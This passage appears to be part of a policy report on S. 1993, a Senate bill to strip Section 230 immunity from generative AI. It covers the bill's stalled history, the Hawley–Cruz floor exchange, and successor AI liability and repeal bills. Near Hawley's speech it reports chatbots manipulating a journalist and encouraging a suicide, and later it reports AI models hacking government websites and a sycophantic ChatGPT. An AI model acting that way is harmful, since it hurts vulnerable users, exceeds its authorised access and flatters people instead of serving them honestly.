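The original developer's larger worry is ordinary tort law, which applies with or without S. 1993. A plaintiff may struggle under tort law too, since Ramakrishnan's article in the Yale Journal on Regulation lists open-source release among the activities that mark the limits of product liability. A 2026 White House framework would give developers more protection. It recommends that states not hold them liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models," according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*. This is close to Duffield's view that the person who misuses a tool should answer for the misuse.

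Thierer and his colleague Shoshana Weissmann worried in their R Street Institute article that S. 1993 would help foreign competitors. They pointed to new open models from two Chinese companies and to the United Arab Emirates' Falcon 180B, which was 2.5 times larger than Meta's LLaMA-2. But those countries do not have Section 230, so their models are poor evidence that open models need it.

Cato's Huddleston (2026) argues in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* that the American AI industry would become less competitive if policy kept competitive open models from being developed in the United States. Whether S. 1993 would have done so depends largely on how courts would have treated the models' hosts.

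### Scaling liability to a company's size

Senator Josh Hawley's office quoted him as saying the bill only meant that "these huge companies can be liable like any other company." The sponsors could have limited the bill's text to such companies. Cistulli notes that the DISCOURSE Act, another Section 230 bill in the same Congress, had a provision for platforms "with a dominant market share." A revenue threshold would have been even simpler, because a court could often check a company's revenue early, without a long argument about how its AI works.

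In a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, Mackenzie Arnold made a similar suggestion about a different problem, the theft of model weights. Arnold said Congress could impose strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, only on the largest developers and exclude smaller, decentralized open-source platforms. Arnold also warned that penalizing companies for stolen weights could lead them to avoid liability by publishing the weights, since public weights can't be stolen.

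Cistulli would scale duties to a company's capacity as well as to the risk its AI poses. Capacity includes size, resources, market reach, and whether the company builds models or only uses them. Size would be measured by the Small Business Administration's standards, which vary by industry. A startup could test its product on real users for perhaps twelve to eighteen months under a regulator's supervision. It would face lighter rules during that time but still need basic safeguards such as bias testing. Companies of every size would have to take reasonable precautions, and a startup that made a sincere effort would get some protection from liability.

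This would reduce regulatory costs more than litigation costs. Whether a startup made a sincere effort is a question of fact, so a plaintiff could demand documents and testimony about it, and the startup could end up paying for discovery that Section 230 now helps some companies avoid. Barring private lawsuits during the supervised trial would save the startup more money but leave anyone the product harmed with less recourse.

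Contracts can move some of the cost from one company to another. A startup that pays a large laboratory for access to a model may negotiate a promise to cover its legal bills, but one that downloads free weights may have no one to negotiate with. Stability AI's licenses for some of its open models prohibit various unlawful or misleading uses, which may give it a claim against a user who breaks the terms, but the licenses do not bind third parties whom the user harms. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* quotes a 1964 California ruling, *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company*, that a seller who had limited its liability by contract was still strictly liable in tort.

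Any exemption for small developers could protect companies that do serious harm. A three-person startup that modifies an open image model to make fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs would fall below almost any size threshold, yet its work is much closer to the deepfake harm the sponsors described than most of what a large laboratory does. Public Knowledge's *Sorry Sydney* argues that shielding language models would leave other people to bear the costs of a barely tested technology while tech companies took the benefits. That objection applies to small companies too.

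Choi's *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* rejects special treatment for open models because it resembles charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits over harm they caused. On this view, giving a model away does not excuse carelessness in making it. Atkinson (2025) would hold open-source developers to the same legal standards as everyone else, with a narrow safe harbor for noncommercial research. The safe harbor would protect a university group that publishes weights, but not a startup with $55,000 a month that builds a product on them.

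## What happened to the bill

Hawley introduced S. 1993 on June 14, 2023, with Blumenthal as the only cosponsor, and the Senate sent it the same day to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The record at GovInfo, the federal government's publishing site, lists no hearing, committee vote or other action after that, so no committee considered adding a size threshold or a safe harbor.

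Six months later, Hawley tried to pass the bill without the committee. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* reports rumors that he planned two attempts to "hotline" it in early December and another on the evening of December 12. Party leaders hotline a bill by asking every senator's office whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the Senate can pass it in moments without debate. Techdirt had heard that Ted Cruz or Rand Paul, both Republicans, might object, but that no Democrat wanted to. Gizmodo's *Should Section 230 Protect AI Companies From Being Sued Out of Existence?* also mentions "rumblings" of a fast track. Hotlines are informal, so these rumors are hard to check.

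### The request for unanimous consent

On December 13, Hawley asked the Senate for unanimous consent, which lets it skip its usual steps if no senator objects. According to the Congressional Record (2023), he asked the Senate to take the bill away from the Commerce Committee, bring it up immediately, treat it as passed and rule out any later motion to reconsider. Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, objected, which ended the attempt.

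Tech Policy Press' *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023), an entry in a legislation tracker, says Hawley's request was "rejected by the Senate." There was no vote, so this doesn't mean that most senators opposed the bill. Cruz's objection would have blocked the request even if every other senator had supported it. Communications Daily's *Davidson Wants NTIA to Focus on Pragmatic, Law-Based AI Solutions* (2023) reports that only Cruz objected on the floor. The other senators' silence isn't evidence that they supported the bill, since nobody else needed to object once he had.

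### What Hawley and Cruz argued

Hawley told the Senate that big technology companies were the only companies "absolutely immune for anything and everything they do." He described a Microsoft chatbot that had urged a journalist to leave his wife, and another chatbot that had asked a man who went on to kill himself why he hadn't done it sooner. Hawley also said that 58% of children had used generative AI in the past year, some of them to deal with anxiety or family conflicts. He wanted parents to be able to sue AI companies as people had sued Johnson & Johnson, which by his account stopped putting asbestos in baby powder because of the lawsuits.

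Section 230 is much narrower than Hawley suggested, since it has exceptions and doesn't protect a company's own content. Techdirt asked what legal claim the journalist could have brought against Microsoft, and pointed out that he had repeatedly prodded the chatbot. He probably had no claim, and S. 1993 would not have given him one. The suicide is a better example because a family might sue for negligence or a defective product. But Hawley exaggerated when he said that parents could do nothing in court about a chatbot that recommended suicide. The *Garcia* suit against Character Technologies went ahead in 2025 without any change to Section 230.

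Hawley also said that every company he asked at Judiciary Committee hearings that year had denied that Section 230 covered its AI. If the companies were right, parents could already sue them. He proposed to "put that to the test" by passing the bill. That is a fair challenge to a company that only runs a chatbot, but less fair to a forum that uses AI only to screen posts.

Much of the rest of his speech was about social media companies removing conservative opinions and posts about COVID-19. The bill would have done little about that, because it applied only where generative AI was involved and kept the protection for removing posts in good faith.

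Cruz complained that the Commerce Committee had not debated or amended the bill, or heard testimony about its effects. He contrasted it with the Senate bill behind the 2018 sex trafficking exception, which had 70 cosponsors, extensive committee debate, and only two votes against it. This seems to be his strongest argument. A committee could have asked whether "involves" was meant to reach AI moderation tools, and fixed the wording if it wasn't. The bill had already been before the committee for six months, but Cruz was in the minority and did not control the agenda.

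He also worried about competition with China. He said investors had put more than $38 billion into American AI startups that year, over 14 times the investment in Chinese AI companies, and he did not want to risk that lead by "unleashing trial lawyers to sue the living daylights out of every technology company." His figures don't show that Section 230 was the reason for the American investment, which came while lawyers were still arguing about whether the law covered AI.

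Cruz criticized Section 230 too, though. He called it too broad and said large companies should lose its protection when they censor speech, but he feared that simply repealing it would lead to more censorship. Techdirt thought most of his reasoning was confused but agreed that repeal would have that effect, since a website that can be sued over its users' posts has a reason to remove more of them. It considered his own proposal unconstitutional because it would force website owners to carry speech they did not want.

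Hawley then reminded Cruz that Cruz had once said the best way to deal with big technology companies might be to let people sue them. Cruz replied that he still liked the idea, but wanted liability to be "focused" and "targeted" at harmful behavior. Hawley answered that they could start by treating technology companies like everyone else. Hawley considered ordinary liability the norm and Section 230 a subsidy. Cruz thought Congress should use liability to target particular conduct, and that S. 1993 targeted a whole industry.

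In his January 2023 podcast interview, Duffield thought it was too early for much regulation of AI, and Cruz similarly told the Senate that a heavy government hand would be dangerous. But Cruz mentioned startups only as a place where people invest, and did not discuss what a lawsuit would cost them or mention open models. His plan to take Section 230 away from companies that censor also fits badly with Duffield's warning in a 2020 letter that changing the law would hurt new companies. Cruz cited no outside critic in the debate, and there is no evidence that Duffield influenced him.

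### The bill expires

Cruz offered to work with Hawley on the bill, but nothing public came of the offer. Hawley was still promoting S. 1993 at a Senate hearing on January 17, 2024, according to his office's *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed, Defends Americans’ Right to Protect Themselves* (2024). The Commerce Committee took no action on the bill, and it lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

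*Section 230 Legislation Tracker* (Vinals Musquera, Hickey and colleagues, 2025) lists no new version of S. 1993 among the next Congress's bills up to October 2, 2025, and no later reintroduction has turned up.

In the meantime, Cruz had passed a much narrower law about deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. He introduced it in June 2024, six months after he blocked S. 1993, and again in January 2025. President Trump signed it that May. It makes it a crime to share intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The law doesn't amend Section 230 and covers only one kind of deepfake, but it lets victims get an image taken down without suing, which S. 1993 would not have done.

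The closest successor to S. 1993 is the Deepfake Liability Act (H.R. 6334), which Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on December 1, 2025. It would let platforms keep Section 230 protection only if they took basic steps to prevent cyberstalking and abusive deepfakes, investigated credible complaints and removed images that victims reported.

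The bill would also make clear that Section 230 does not automatically cover AI-generated content, according to Deseret News (2025). Free Speech Coalition's *Deepfake Liability Act*, a summary by the adult entertainment industry's trade association, goes further, saying the bill excludes such content from the immunity. On either description, this part of the bill depends on what the AI generated, whereas S. 1993 depended more broadly on whether the company's conduct involved generative AI. The Free Speech Coalition lists no action on H.R. 6334 after its introduction.

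### Treating AI as a product

Hawley's later proposals apply the baby powder comparison more directly than S. 1993 did. On September 29, 2025, he and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which classifies AI systems as products. In a statement published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Hawley said that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and asked why AI should be any different.

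Unlike S. 1993, the AI LEAD Act would give victims a new claim. They could sue a developer in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breaking an express promise about a product, or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. State attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue too. The National Law Review notes that the act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. A claimant would still have to prove that the product caused the harm.

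Section 230 might not block such claims, although design claims against online services have had mixed results in court.

The act would treat small companies unevenly. A company that only deploys an AI system could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer is available and solvent. That would help a startup that builds on a large laboratory's model, but it might not help one that uses free weights from a university group that has since disbanded, because the victim would have no solvent developer to sue.

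According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, the act also limits a developer's strict liability when a deployer has made a major unauthorized change to the system. Developers of open models would want to rely on this if someone retrained a model to remove its safeguards. But many of them give everyone permission to modify their models, so a court might decide that the change was authorized.

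Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as cosponsors in March 2026. In June, WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee as its latest action, and no later vote has been found.

Hawley announced another liability bill on September 29, 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked government websites and outside companies. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. On October 1, Roll Call described the bill as upcoming, but Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced it.

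This bill is closer to Duffield's view that people should be responsible for how they use a tool, although it would also hold the toolmaker responsible. Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness, so a small developer who made an honest mistake would have a good defense. But recklessness is a question of fact, so the developer might still have to pay for discovery.

Hawley still faces the objection that Cruz raised in 2023. At a hearing on September 30, 2026, his fellow Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that state tort law could already be used to hold AI companies accountable, but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

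### Repealing Section 230 altogether

Other members of Congress want to repeal Section 230 for everyone. On March 18, 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's alert *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

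Blackburn's draft would end even the Section 230 protection that S. 1993 left in place. For example, a knitting site that had never used AI would lose that protection against suits over what its members wrote.

The draft would also create new claims against AI developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, covering harm to reputation as well as physical injury. Companies could not enforce contract terms that unreasonably limit their liability. Anyone who substantially modified an AI product would count as its developer, so a startup that retrained an open model could face the same claims as the lab that made it.

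Sen. Marsha Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft by March 20, 2026. The text from her office, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, leaves the bill number blank, and no numbered version has turned up since.

Two shorter bills to repeal Section 230 do have numbers. The Sunset Section 230 Act (S. 3546) would also repeal the law two years after enactment. Its sponsors introduced it on December 17, 2025, and it went to the Commerce Committee. PolicySoup's *Sunset Section 230 Act* still listed it there in July 2026. The House's Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act (H.R. 6746) would end the law on December 31, 2026. Free Speech Coalition's *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* lists no action after its introduction.

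### Cato's response and the new Congress

No comment by Duffield on these later bills has turned up. The Cato Institute published a critique of Blackburn's draft, part of which closely resembles the second objection attributed to Duffield. According to the critique, large laboratories can handle private lawsuits, but smaller companies may struggle with the cost, leaving them less money for their products "even if the company ultimately wins in court." It also calls repealing Section 230 a bad idea.

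Cato would rather have state attorneys general enforce existing law against companies that knowingly release flawed tools. That would protect small developers from people hoping for a quick settlement. But a parent whose child was harmed would have to wait for an official to take up the case, which Hawley wanted to avoid.

The critique also argues that product liability suits AI badly because nobody can fully predict what a model will do. Its example is a flattering version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI corrected after users complained. Quick correction helps a company that runs its own chatbot, but not a developer who has already published a model's weights. Unpredictability can also be a reason for liability, since a company that knows its product may behave strangely can test it more, warn people or buy insurance, while the person the product harms usually can't.

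Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before it ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, as S. 1993 did. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported in September that senators were also discussing a "duty of care" that would require AI developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Cato's Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects many members of the next Congress to want strict AI rules, but notes that their bills would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.
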